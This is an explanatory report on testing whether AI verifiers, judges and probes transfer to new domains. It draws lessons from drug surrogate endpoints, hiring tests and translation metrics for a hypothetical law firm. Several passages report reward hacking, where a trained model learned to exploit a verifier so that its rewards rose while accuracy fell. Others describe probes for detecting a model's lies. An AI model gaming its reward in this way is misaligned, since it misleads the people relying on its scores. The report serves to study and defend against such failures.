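To select drafts, the firm needs labels for the memos chosen by the whole procedure, run with the same number of drafts and the same selection rule it will use in practice. The partners could compare each chosen memo with a random draft from the same batch. The number of drafts matters because a filter can do harm when there are few alternatives. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, with only one attempt per software problem, rejecting low-scoring fixes lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

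As with a fine-tuned judge, a proxy needs to be tested again when the model drafting the answers changes. Across 17 models, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* found that the share of wrong programs passing a fixed set of tests ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Reward models also tended to pass more of a stronger model's wrong answers at a fixed cut-off. Adjusting the cut-off for each model removed that difference, but a fixed test suite has no cut-off to adjust.

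Evidence that a proxy is safe to train on has to come from the training run itself, because the model's answers change as it learns. The firm would need partners to label new answers at intervals, on questions not used in training, and compare their verdicts with the proxy's rewards. One early check would not be enough, since the exploitation in Huang and colleagues' main experiment appeared only after about 450 steps.

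Before training, the firm can also test the proxy on empty answers and gibberish, which need no expert labels. A proxy that accepts them is unsafe to train on, even if a particular run goes well. The off-the-shelf verifier in Huang and colleagues' experiments accepted many such answers without visibly disrupting training, perhaps because the model being trained was too weak to find the flaw. Selection is cheaper for the firm than training, because partners would need to label memos only when the procedure or drafting model changed, while training would require new labels for as long as it continued.

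## What have medicine, hiring tests and machine translation learned about reusing a proxy?

Long before AI verifiers existed, doctors, employers and translation researchers had to decide when to trust a proxy in a new setting. Medicine usually requires new evidence for each new use of a proxy. Research on hiring tests offers the best precedent for trusting a proxy without a local study, although later work lowered many of its estimates. In machine translation, whose metrics most resemble AI verifiers, the best metric has varied by use and by year.

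### Drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for what patients care about, such as living longer. The *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*, from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives the legal definition of a surrogate as a marker, such as a laboratory measurement or a scan, that does not directly measure clinical benefit. A marker known to predict benefit can support traditional approval of a drug, while one that is only "reasonably likely" to predict it can support accelerated approval.

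The best-known failure involved heart patients. A heart attack often leaves the heart prone to extra beats. According to *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias*, doctors wanted to suppress these beats because they can turn into ventricular fibrillation, which is often fatal. Flecainide and encainide suppressed the beats, so the drugs seemed likely to save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested that assumption. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* gives the results. The researchers assigned 755 patients to one of the two drugs and 743 to a placebo. They stopped the trial early, after an average of ten months, because the risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The risk of death from an irregular heartbeat was 3.6 times as high. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that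 the drugs had nevertheless suppressed the extra beats. A follow-up trial of a third drug also ended early because more patients died on it than on the placebo.

Doctors then overgeneralised from CAST itself, according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*. Everyone in the trial had had a heart attack within the previous two years, but doctors extended the warning to people with heart conditions the trial had not studied. Evidence that a proxy fails does not always carry over to other domains either, so a judge that fails on legal memos might still work on discharge notes.

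### Why correlation among patients is not enough

Suppose 20% of patients with frequent extra heartbeats die within a year, compared with 5% of patients with few. If the extra beats cause the additional deaths, a drug that suppresses them could cut deaths from 20% to 5%. If damaged heart muscle causes both the beats and the deaths, the drug leaves the damage in place and 20% still die. If the drug also triggers a more dangerous rhythm, more than 20% die. The correlation in untreated patients is the same in all three cases.

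In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter requirement, which *Informed decision‐making* sets out. A test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. The central condition is

λ_T(*t* | *S*(*t*), *Z*) = λ_T(*t* | *S*(*t*)),

where λ_T is the patient's risk of the outcome at time *t*, *S*(*t*) is the surrogate's history up to then, and *Z* is the treatment. Once a doctor knows the surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received should add nothing to the prediction. The surrogate must also predict the outcome. The CAST drugs violated the central condition, since patients taking them had fewer extra beats but a higher risk of death.

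For the law firm, *Z* could be the model that drafted a memo. Once the partners know the memo's score, learning which model wrote it should not change their estimate of how likely the memo is to be correct. This condition is hard to meet because a change in the base rate alone can violate it. A memo with the same score is less likely to be correct when the model that wrote it is usually wrong.

Prentice's condition is also hard to verify. A trial has to show that the treatment has no further effect once researchers account for the surrogate, and a single trial usually has too little statistical power for this (*How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*). Even a surrogate that passes may not cause the outcome, because the statistical model omits common causes such as damaged muscle (*Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints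 in drug development process*). A reporting guideline for trials, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, calls the criteria conceptually important but "of limited usefulness in practice". *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures* (Buyse, 2011) adds that Prentice's definition may have made researchers too pessimistic about whether any measure could qualify.

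### Counting trials instead of patients

Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and colleagues developed an alternative that compares many trials. For each trial *i*, researchers estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, α_*i*, and its effect on the true outcome, β_*i*. They then fit a line through the trials:

β_*i* = *a* + *b*α_*i* + error.

The trial-level *R*² is the share of the variation in β that the line explains. Suppose four drugs lower a marker by 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and prevent 1, 2, 3 and 4 deaths per 100 patients. The *R*² is 1, and the line predicts that a fifth drug that lowers the marker by 25% will prevent 2.5 deaths per 100 patients. Now suppose the four drugs instead prevent 3, −2, 1 and 2 deaths (the second drug causes two). The *R*² is zero, and a fifth drug's effect on the marker doesn't help predict how many deaths it will prevent, even if patients with a lower marker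 lived longer within every trial.

Ten trials with 1,000 patients each involve 10,000 people but give only ten points for fitting the line. Recruiting more patients to each trial makes the points more precise but doesn't add more points.

A comparable study of a verifier would treat each change to a model, such as a new training method or a larger number of drafts, as a trial. Researchers would measure how much the change raised the verifier's scores and how much it raised true accuracy. A verifier can separate right answers from wrong ones within every batch even if increases in its scores don't reliably predict increases in accuracy. In Huang and colleagues' training experiment, the fine-tuned verifier's rewards rose while the share of correct answers fell.

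The comparison with medicine does not apply when nobody is changing anything. If the firm only wants to know which of last year's memos are likely to be wrong, there is no treatment, and an ordinary correlation in a sample of those memos is good evidence. The firm also needs a surrogate less than a drug company does, because a partner can check a memo this week, while measuring survival can take years.

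### Approval for one use at a time

Each row of the FDA's table gives a disease, a patient population, a surrogate, the drug's mechanism of action and the type of approval the surrogate can support. The FDA decides case by case, and warns drug makers not to assume that a surrogate accepted in one clinical setting will be appropriate in another.

The right proxy can depend on how a drug works, even when the disease and patients are the same. Acromegaly is a disorder in which the body produces too much growth hormone. For drugs that reduce the hormone's release, the table lists two blood measurements, growth hormone and IGF-1, another hormone. For drugs that block the growth hormone receptor, it lists only IGF-1, presumably because these drugs can work without lowering growth hormone.

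Some surrogates are approved more broadly. The table describes blood pressure in hypertension as "mechanism agnostic", meaning it is not tied to one causal pathway. But even this entry specifies a disease and a patient group, so it is closer to a named-domains claim than a general one.

The osteoporosis rule allows limited transfer. Bone density is an acceptable main endpoint for treating men, but only after researchers have shown that the treatment reduces new spinal fractures in postmenopausal women. The firm could similarly accept a judge's scores as evidence that a drafting model works on tax memos, but only after partners had confirmed that the same model writes correct employment memos. The firm would still need evidence that the judge works on both kinds of memo, just as the bone-density rule depends on knowledge about bones in men and women.

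The table cannot show how often surrogates succeed, because the FDA leaves out those whose follow-up trials failed to confirm a benefit. It also omits the evidence for each entry. A researcher quoted by the medical news site MDedge called this a missing "key column".

### The case for trusting a hiring test elsewhere

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists believed that each employer had to validate its own hiring tests, because the same test might predict job performance well at one company and poorly at another. The apparent reason was that the jobs or workplaces differed. In 1977 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued that much of this variation came from small samples and other statistical flaws. Their argument, known as validity generalization, is the strongest one for using a proxy where nobody has tested it.

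Suppose a test has a true correlation of 0.25 with job performance at every company, and each company studies 70 workers. With *n* workers and a true correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the observed correlations is about

(1 − ρ²)/√(*n* − 1),

or 0.113 here. About 95% of the companies would find correlations between 0.03 and 0.47. Nearly half would find no statistically significant relationship, and might wrongly conclude that the test does not work for them.

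Schmidt and Hunter's method subtracts the variation that chance would produce from the observed variation. If the observed correlations have a standard deviation of 0.13, their variance is 0.0169. Sampling error accounts for 0.0127 of that, or about three-quarters. The remaining variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.065 in the true correlations. If the true correlations are roughly bell-shaped around 0.25, about 90% of companies have one above 0.17, so even before running its own study, a new company could reasonably expect the test to help.

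That conclusion requires studies from many employers, each measuring both test scores and job performance. A thousand workers at one company would not be enough, because they would not show how much results vary between companies. The variation that remains after the subtraction also has to be small compared with the average. Finally, the new job has to resemble those in the studies, with a similar test and a similar definition of good performance.

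A later dispute concerned the size of the correlations. Companies know the job performance only of people they hired. If they hired people with high test scores, the scores of their workers vary less than those of all applicants, and the observed correlation is too low. Researchers correct for this range restriction with a formula:

corrected *r* = *Ur*/√(1 + (*U*² − 1)*r*²),

where *U* is the standard deviation of the applicants' scores divided by that of the workers' scores. With an observed correlation of 0.25 and a *U* of 1.5, the corrected value is 0.36.

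*Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) concluded that earlier reviews had often overcorrected for employees' test scores varying less than applicants' scores. Many studies tested existing employees who had not been selected with that test, so their scores may have varied almost as much as applicants' scores. The revision lowered the estimated correlation between cognitive ability and job performance from 0.51 to 0.31. If scores and performance follow bell curves, a test with the lower correlation ranks about 60 of every 100 pairs of applicants correctly, compared with 67 for the higher one. Structured interviews may now be the best predictor, according to *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, an article from SIOP, the professional society for industrial psychologists. Other psychologists dispute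 the revision, arguing that it removes corrections that many studies needed and does not account for how complex each job is.

Sackett and colleagues still consider hiring tests useful. They mainly lower the estimate of how much a test helps, and they do not return to the belief that every employer needs a separate study. But their revision is a warning for anyone who wants to reuse a proxy, because the same flawed correction had inflated results in many settings, and combining more studies would not have exposed the error.

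Validity generalization gives some reason not to read too much into small differences in verifiers' results across subjects. For example, the mathematical scorer's gains in law, history and health were all within half a point of each other on about 150 questions or fewer. Other differences are far too large to attribute to chance. In the VerifyBench tests, one version of xVerify accepted 97% of correct chemistry answers but only 56% of correct mathematics answers. Even with just 100 correct answers in each subject, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 12 points.

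Evidence about hiring tests also stays useful for longer than evidence about verifiers. The abilities that help people do a job change slowly, so psychologists can combine studies from several decades. Studies of verifiers test them on answers from models that may be out of use within a year.

### BLEU and its narrow success

BLEU, a translation metric from 2002, counts how many short sequences of words in a machine's translation also appear in a human one. In *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, Reiter (2018) compares it to a surrogate endpoint and asks how well it predicts human judgments. The review covers 284 correlations from 34 papers and uses standards borrowed from medicine, under which a correlation of at least 0.85 is high and one between 0.70 and 0.85 is medium.

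BLEU's correlations with human evaluations were mostly medium or high when researchers used it to compare whole translation systems, but poor when they used it to judge individual translations or systems that generate other kinds of text. Reiter concludes that BLEU can help developers discard bad ideas while building translation systems, but should not be the main evidence that a new system is better.

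The results varied widely even within the supported use. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares metrics with new human judgments every year. For systems translating news from English to German, BLEU's correlation with those judgments was −0.43 in 2009, 0.83 in 2013 and 0.22 in 2014. Reiter takes such swings as a sign that BLEU's validity depends heavily on context. Sampling error may also have played a large part, as Schmidt and Hunter found with hiring tests, though it probably doesn't explain all of the variation. With ten systems and a true correlation of 0.5, the observed correlation would fall between about −0.2 and 0.86 in 95% of studies.

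The human judgments were themselves proxies for usefulness. None of the 34 papers measured how translations or other texts affected people in real use. Only one compared systems' BLEU scores with performance on a task, and all its correlations were low or negative.

### Learned metrics in a new domain

Newer metrics such as COMET are language models trained further on human ratings of translations. WMT's organisers described such metrics as "robust to different domains" in their 2022 evaluation. However, much of the training data came from earlier WMT evaluations, which often covered the same kinds of text.

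*Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (Zouhar, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tested this claim on summaries of biomedical papers. Linguists with medical experience made about 25,000 judgments across 11 language pairs. The table shows how well some of the metrics agreed with human judgments, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Metric | WMT texts | Biomedical texts |
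|---|---|---|
| Average of three word-matching metrics | 0.142 | 0.168 |
| Prism, with no training on human ratings | 0.216 | 0.242 |
| COMET, 2022 version | 0.304 | 0.269 |
| GEMBA, a prompted language model | 0.280 | 0.159 |

COMET's lead over the word-matching metrics shrank by more than a third, from 0.162 to 0.101, while Prism's stayed at about 0.074. GEMBA lost its lead entirely. Zouhar and colleagues compare leads because a test set's difficulty affects every metric's correlation. They assume that word-matching metrics work equally well in both domains. That is questionable, because among those metrics BLEU's correlation rose from 0.134 to 0.213 while TER's fell from 0.140 to 0.100.

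Even so, a version of COMET was the best metric on biomedical text. A developer who chose COMET for its WMT results would have chosen well but overestimated how well it would perform. In a separate experiment on three language pairs, 1,000 biomedical judgments raised COMET's correlation from 0.287 to 0.313, and 6,000 raised it to 0.328.

The study covers only one new domain, and training on human ratings does not always limit the domains where a metric works. In *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References* (2023), such training improved Prism on an unseen test set across several domains and language pairs.

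### A ranking that changed within a year

Later WMT evaluations show that the best metric can also change. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) used harder, longer passages and 16 language pairs, 14 of them with human reference translations. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent's Hunyuan team, 2026) reproduces results from the 2026 evaluation for eight priority translation directions. The table compares chrF, which matches short sequences of characters, with COMET and a prompted language model, which was GPT-4.1 in 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026. Higher scores are better, but only scores in the same column are comparable.

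| Metric | Ranking systems, 2025 | Judging passages, 2025 | Ranking systems, 2026 | Judging passages, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| COMET, 2022 version | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| Prompted language model | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.920 | 0.735 |

In 2025, GPT-4.1 was the best of the three at ranking translation systems and the worst at comparing translations of a single passage. A developer who validated it on ranking systems and then used it to choose between two translations would have done better with chrF, a much simpler metric from 2015. By 2026 the language model led on both tasks. Newer models probably explain part of the change, but the organisers also used different translation directions and a different measure for passages.

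COMET ranked translation systems poorly in 2025 because some developers had tuned their systems to score well on such metrics. When Lavie and colleagues kept only systems unlikely to have been tuned this way, COMET's score for ranking systems rose from 0.709 to 0.770 and most of its gap with chrF disappeared. Optimising for the proxy had made it less accurate for everyone who used it to compare systems.

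The metrics also had trouble with new kinds of mistakes. Some systems translating from English into Serbian used the Latin alphabet instead of the required Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each metric identified translations that a human had rated catastrophic. A second human had an F1 score of 86%, while GPT-4.1 had 74%, COMET 42% and chrF 17%. The researchers used the human labels to choose the best cut-off for each metric, so a user without labels would probably do worse.

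Poor reference translations also hurt some metrics much more than others. Word-matching metrics scored about 0.15 lower at ranking translation systems in language pairs with weak references than in those with strong ones, while several language-model judges that did not use references scored higher. The firm would face the same risk if it compared new memos with old ones that contained mistakes.

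Translation is an easier test of transfer than the firm's move from mathematics to law. Translations of news stories and medical abstracts both have to preserve the meaning of a text that the metric takes as input. A legal memo also has to be right about cases that may not appear in it. COMET's partial success on medical text is therefore weak evidence that a mathematical scorer will work on legal memos.

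### The unit of evidence

In all three fields, the sample size that matters is the number of settings in which researchers compared the proxy with the outcome. Researchers count trials in medicine, studies at different employers in hiring, and translation systems at WMT when a metric is used to rank them. For a claim that a verifier works in new subjects, they would count domains, so 100,000 labelled mathematics answers provide evidence from only one domain.

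Domains are harder to count than trials or employers because nobody has agreed where one ends and the next begins. Tax and employment memos might count as one domain or two. Subject labels can also miss the differences that matter most. For instance, Mishra and colleagues' medical probes lost far more accuracy when applied to a different medical exam than when applied to a different specialty.

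## What would a convincing test of transfer contain?

Suppose the company proposes using its mathematics scorer on the law firm's contract law memos. The partners want a test that the scorer could fail, so that a pass is evidence that it works on the memos. Most parts of such a test can be modeled on published studies, several of which show how weak transfer can look strong when a part is missing.

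### Setting the pass mark in advance

A claim that the scorer works in contract law can be tested only if it specifies the memos, the use and the errors the firm can tolerate. For example, the company might claim that, at the cut-off already used for mathematics, the scorer accepts at least 90% of correct contract memos written by the firm's current drafting model and at most 7% of wrong ones.

The 7% comes from the partners wanting 95% of accepted memos to be correct. Suppose 60 of every 100 drafts are correct and the scorer accepts 90% of those, or 54. It can then accept at most 54 × 5/95, or about 2.8, of the 40 wrong drafts, which is 7%. If the firm meant to pick the best of sixteen drafts, it would have to set a limit on errors among the picked memos, since these include the ones the scorer overrates.

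The partners should write these numbers down before they see any results. In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) built a detector that uses a model's activations to judge whether its written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. They predicted that the detector could judge at least 60% of the reasoning samples with an error rate of no more than 25%, but it could judge only 50% within that limit. They reported a failure because they had fixed the limit in advance. With a limit of 30%, the detector would have judged 61% of the samples, so anyone free to choose the limit afterwards could have reported a success.

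### Labels from lawyers

At least two contract lawyers should label each memo independently, without seeing its score. Their level of agreement limits what the test can show. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for agreement below chance.

Legal experts' agreement varies widely with the task. Two licensed lawyers who graded answers to the Greek bar exam in *GreekBarBench* (2025) had an alpha of 0.74. In *JUDGEBERT* (2025), annotators who judged whether a rewritten sentence kept its legal meaning had an alpha of 0.10, which is too low for their labels to be usable as a test. The three experts who graded law-school exam answers for *LEXam* (2025) fell in between, with a weighted kappa of 0.49. Seniority may not improve agreement. In *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (2024), senior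 lawyers looking for issues in contracts agreed slightly less with one another than junior lawyers did.

An average can also obscure which questions examiners disagree on. The three Thai examiners in Akarajaradwong and colleagues' study had an alpha of 0.36 over all fifteen essays. It was 0.75 on the ten essays that the grading rules covered clearly and −0.34 on the five that the rules did not address. Those five concerned when a director's act binds a company, a question that contract lawyers also face. The firm would do better to decide how to mark such memos before the test than to average conflicting marks.

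A few labelling mistakes can use up the whole error allowance. Suppose the lawyers mark 3 of the 60 correct memos in the earlier set of 100 drafts as wrong. The test then contains 43 memos labelled wrong. A perfect scorer would accept three of them, giving it an apparent false-accept rate of 7%, which is the limit.

Labels from a language model can distort a test's results more, even when the model has the official answer. *Beyond Case Law* compared such a grader with human graders on questions about statutes. Of every 1,000 answers, the model accepted 9 that people considered wrong and rejected 108 that they considered correct. Those 108 were among 379 rejections, so if the model's verdicts had served as labels, a perfect verifier would have appeared to accept 28% of wrong answers.

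Narrower questions produce better labels. When experts in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) judged each point in an answer separately instead of rating the whole answer from 1 to 5, their agreement on correctness improved by 11%. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) divided seven licensed Korean lawyers into two groups that could not confer. For each of the same 300 legal issues, both groups recorded whether the model's response had covered it and reached the right conclusion. The lawyers did not know how their verdicts would be converted into a score. The firm could copy this design by listing the issues that each contract question raises. It should keep the memos on which its lawyers still disagree and report them separately, because a test without them would support claims only about clear cases.

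A scorer's consistency cannot replace labels. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-item checklists. A standard reliability coefficient was 0.522 for the model's verdicts and 0.523 for the true ones. The coefficient depended mainly on how much the answers differed, and it did not reflect that the model had marked 10.4% of the missing items as present.

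### Freezing the scorer and holding out the domain

Before anyone looks at the contract labels, the company must fix the scorer's weights, any prompt, the rule for combining step scores and the cut-off. If it tries ten cut-offs on the labelled memos and reports the best, it has used those memos for tuning.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tests verifiers on mathematics. For each permitted rate of rejecting valid solutions, it chooses the cut-off that catches the most invalid ones, using the same solutions it reports results on. That is a fair way to compare methods at their best, but a firm new to contract scoring would not know the best cut-off.

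Choosing the best of many options can produce an apparent gain even when there is no real signal. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* measured this effect by shuffling the correctness labels and then picking the layer where a probe did best. The probe still beat a classifier that saw only the question text by 0.6 points on average, and by at least 1.3 points in the top 5% of shuffles. For its transfer tests, the study kept the whole probe fixed, including the averages used to standardise the activations.

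The company must also keep contract law out of the scorer's training, tuning and calibration. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), a paper on a language model for Japanese law, tests contract review on contracts left entirely out of training. This is a sound test of performance on new contracts but not of transfer, since the model was trained on other contracts.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) goes further by testing a probe on a type of argument absent from its training data. The study's examples have 30 logical structures, each of which appears in every subject. It trains a probe on 29 structures, tests it on the remaining one, and repeats this for every structure. A probe that had only memorised which structures tend to go with "yes" would fail. If the company later trained a scorer on several subjects, it could leave out one subject at a time in the same way.

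The general training of the scorer's language model will have included text about contract law, and nobody can undo that. The test can therefore show only that the scorer needed no labelled examples from contract law.

### Separating the subject from everything else

A mathematics test and a contract test may differ in subject, in difficulty and in which model wrote the answers. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that difficulty and the choice of answering model affect different error rates. They used fifteen language models both to write and to verify answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and defined a question's difficulty by how often the fifteen models solved it. Verifiers accepted a larger share of correct answers on easy questions than on hard ones, but difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong answers they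 caught. When a stronger model wrote the answers, verifiers caught far fewer of the wrong ones and accepted only slightly more of the correct ones.

Suppose the company validated its scorer on a weak model's attempts at hard mathematics problems, and the firm then tries it on a strong model's memos about routine contract questions. The scorer will probably accept a larger share of correct answers because the questions are easier, and a larger share of wrong ones because the model is stronger. Both changes could occur even if the move from mathematics to law had no effect.

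The firm and the company could isolate the effect of the subject by having the same two models, one weak and one strong, answer easy and hard questions in both subjects, which gives eight groups of answers. Comparing the same model's answers to hard contract questions and hard mathematics questions would remove most of the confounding from difficulty and model strength. They could use the lawyers' verdicts on several models' memos to identify the hard contract questions.

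### What to compare the score with

Suppose the scorer chooses one of sixteen drafts for each contract question, and the lawyers approve 67% of its choices. That number means little alone. Invented results for four other methods show how to read it:

| How the firm picks a draft | Correct picks (%) |
|---|---|
| At random | 60 |
| Majority vote on the conclusion | 65 |
| A rule based on length and formatting | 66 |
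| Mathematics scorer | 67 |
| Scorer trained on contract memos | 80 |

The mathematics scorer beats a random pick by seven points, but a vote achieves most of that gain for free. (A vote is possible here only if each question turns on a short answer, such as whether a clause is enforceable. The firm would then take any draft from the larger group.)

A scorer trained on contract memos shows how much improvement was possible. In this example it reaches 80%, so the mathematics scorer, at 67%, missed most of the available gain. If the contract scorer had also reached only 67%, the drafts or the labels would be the limit, and the mathematics scorer would have transferred about as well as any scorer could.

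Including the rule based on length and formatting guards against mistaking surface cues for a general signal of correctness. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, a probe predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether a small Qwen model would answer correctly. Always guessing the more common outcome gave 70.0%, so the probe seemed to add 12 points. But a classifier that used only the question's wording, length, subject and rough difficulty reached 80.0%, so the model's activations added about two points.

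### Retention

Retention is the share of above-chance performance that a verifier keeps in the new domain:

retention = (target score − chance in the target) / (source score − chance in the source).

Chance is an AUROC of 0.5 in both domains, so a scorer with an AUROC of 0.90 in mathematics and 0.70 in contract law has a retention of 0.20/0.40, or 50%. Zero retention means the scorer does no better than guessing in the new domain, and negative retention means it does worse.

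Mohammad and colleagues trained their detector separately on school mathematics, competition mathematics, common-sense questions and a mixture of hard reasoning tasks, and tested each version on all four. The AUROC was 0.75 to 0.78 on the kind of question used in training and 0.60 to 0.65 on the others, averaging 0.63. This means the detector ranked about 76 of every 100 pairs correctly on the kind of question it was trained on, and 63 on the others. They call this strong cross-domain performance, but retention is only about 49%.

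The detector transferred between the two kinds of mathematics no better than in most of the other moves. It did worse on a different language model, where its average AUROC fell to 0.58, a retention of about 31%. The loss between domains is somewhat uncertain, because another table in *SIFT* gives a cross-domain AUROC of 0.71, which would mean a retention of 84%. The detector tests whether reasoning is faithful, not whether an answer is correct, so these figures illustrate how to calculate retention but do not predict how well a correctness scorer would transfer.

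When a test uses accuracy instead of AUROC, the chance baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the more common label. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (November 2026) transferred probes between three question sets, and the table gives their margins over that baseline in percentage points.

| Model | Average margin on the source questions | Average margin on other questions | Retention |
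|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | +18.9 | +15.2 | 81% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +8.7 | −1.2 | −14% |
| Gemma 2 2B | +13.1 | −7.0 | −54% |

The Gemma probe did better than the Qwen probe on its source questions but worse after transfer, so source results alone would have ranked the two incorrectly for transfer. The average also hides how much Gemma's transfers varied. Four of the six beat the constant guess, but accuracy collapsed in both transfers to the PopQA dataset. In one of them, the probe was right 38% of the time, compared with 80% for the constant guess. A cut-off carried over from questions that Gemma answers correctly more often could cause such a collapse even if the probe still ranked answers well. Reporting an AUROC for each transfer would help distinguish a bad cut-off from a bad ranking.

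The same ratio can be calculated with a baseline other than chance. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, for example, the mathematical scorer's advantage over majority voting in law was only 7% of its advantage in mathematics.

Retention should appear next to the AUROC scores. A fall from 0.99 to 0.745 and a fall from 0.60 to 0.55 both give 50% retention, but only the first leaves a scorer worth using. When the source AUROC is barely above chance, a change of one or two points can also change the ratio a lot.

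### When perfect transfer means little

*Rift* reports a retention of 100%. A small Qwen model answered questions about twelve facts from each of three subjects (geography, science and history), honestly in one condition and lying on instruction in the other. A probe trained on the model's activations in any one subject separated lies from honest answers in each of the other two with an AUROC of 1.000.

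But every prompt that asked for a lie used the same template, an invitation to play a fiction game, while the honest prompts were short direct questions. A program that searched the prompts for the word "fiction" would also have scored 1.000 in every subject. The probe may have learned only to detect such wording, a possibility that *Rift* raises.

Further experiments in the same study trained the probe on lies told in the fiction game and tested it on lies told to win a bluffing game, or the reverse. The two sets of lies came from different model families. The average AUROC was 0.821. This is better evidence of transfer than the perfect scores, because the probe could no longer rely on the fiction template to identify lies.

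Prompt length was another possible shortcut, since the prompts used to elicit lies were longer. Padding the honest prompts to the same length hardly affected transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2, and the AUROC stayed at 0.87 to 0.90. But transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly zero. The padding itself seems to have disrupted Phi-3, so the cause of the drop remains unclear.

The firm could easily make the same mistake if, to get wrong memos quickly, it asked the drafting model to insert an error into each correct one. If the altered memos were slightly longer, or repeated a phrase from the instructions, a scorer could identify them without checking any law. For the main test, the same model should therefore write all the memos from the same prompt, and lawyers should then sort them into correct and wrong.

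Even widely used sets of labels contain such cues. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* trained simple predictors to pick which of two answers was labeled better, using only surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. The predictors matched 55% to 67% of the labels, while guessing would match half. (The paper's abstract gives this range for five public sets, but its results include a paired figure for only four, because the fifth contains ratings of single answers.) The highest figure was for MT-Bench, whose labels are human votes, so matching 67% of those votes does not show that a judge understands the answers.

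Removing one cue can introduce another. RewardBench was designed to keep preferred answers from being longer than rejected ones, so that a reward model could not succeed by favouring length. As a result, a rule that always picks the shorter answer is right on 59.7% of the pairs. RM-Bench, which presents each pair of answers in three different styles, had the weakest surface cues, at 55%. The firm could similarly have each memo rewritten in several house styles.

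### Two kinds of edit

A surface baseline can show that a shortcut might explain a result. The firm can test whether the scorer responds to the law by changing one thing in a memo and scoring it again. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* uses two measures for this kind of test. Invariance is the share of harmless edits that leave the verdict unchanged, and sensitivity is the share of meaningful edits that change it.

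A test of transfer must report invariance and sensitivity separately, because a useless judge can still average 0.5 across the two. This happens with a judge that accepts everything, which has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, and with one that reverses its verdict after every edit, which has the opposite scores.

The study applied the test to seven LLM judges that assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Harmless edits changed formatting, word order or tone. Meaningful edits made a claim cover more cases or removed a qualification. Three people checked the edits without knowing which sentence was the original, and the study kept only the edits that a majority agreed had the intended effect. It then set each judge's cut-off so that at least 90% of verdicts survived harmless edits. On average, the judges' verdicts were stable under harmless edits (invariance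 0.945), but the judges missed about two-thirds of the meaningful ones (sensitivity 0.319).

The judges detected 45% of the edits that strengthened a quantifier, for example from "some" to "all", but only 21% of those that removed a hedge such as "may". Missing so many removed hedges would be a serious weakness in contract law, where "the court may enforce the clause" and "the court will enforce the clause" are different advice. The judges were mostly small, cheap models, and the best of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a sensitivity of 0.56. Leading models may do better, but a firm should test a model on such edits before relying on it.

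For contract memos, a meaningful edit might turn "the buyer must notify the seller" into "the seller must notify the buyer". Both sentences contain the same words, so counting words cannot distinguish them. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* includes 600 false conclusions that each differ from a true one by a single change, and 24 of them are of this kind.

Harmless edits need as much care as meaningful ones. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* had to discard two types of edit meant only to lengthen a sentence, because its editing model had added phrases such as "as is well known", which people reasonably read as a new claim. The firm's lawyers should therefore confirm that harmless edits leave the legal advice unchanged and that meaningful ones alter it.

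The test should also include correct answers that take an unusual route. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) tested how well language models check solutions to linear equations step by step. Models that did well on standard solutions often failed on valid ones that took different steps. A contract memo might likewise reach the right result by arguing from reliance on a broken promise where most lawyers would discuss consideration. The company can run the mathematical version itself before the firm pays any lawyers, and a scorer that fails it is a poor candidate for law.

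Some verdicts change without any edit. Mohammad and colleagues trained each of six detectors four times from different random starting points, then compared the disagreements among the four versions with the verdict changes that followed harmless edits. Randomness in training accounted for 82% of those changes in one detector and 27% to 30% in the other five, although *SIFT* describes it as the main cause in all six. The firm's scorer is frozen, so retraining won't affect the test. But if its score varies from run to run, the firm should score unedited memos several times and subtract that variation.

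### How many memos?

Suppose lawyers identify *n* wrong memos, each on a different question, and the scorer accepts none of them. If its true false-accept rate were *f*, the chance of this result would be

(1 − *f*)ⁿ.

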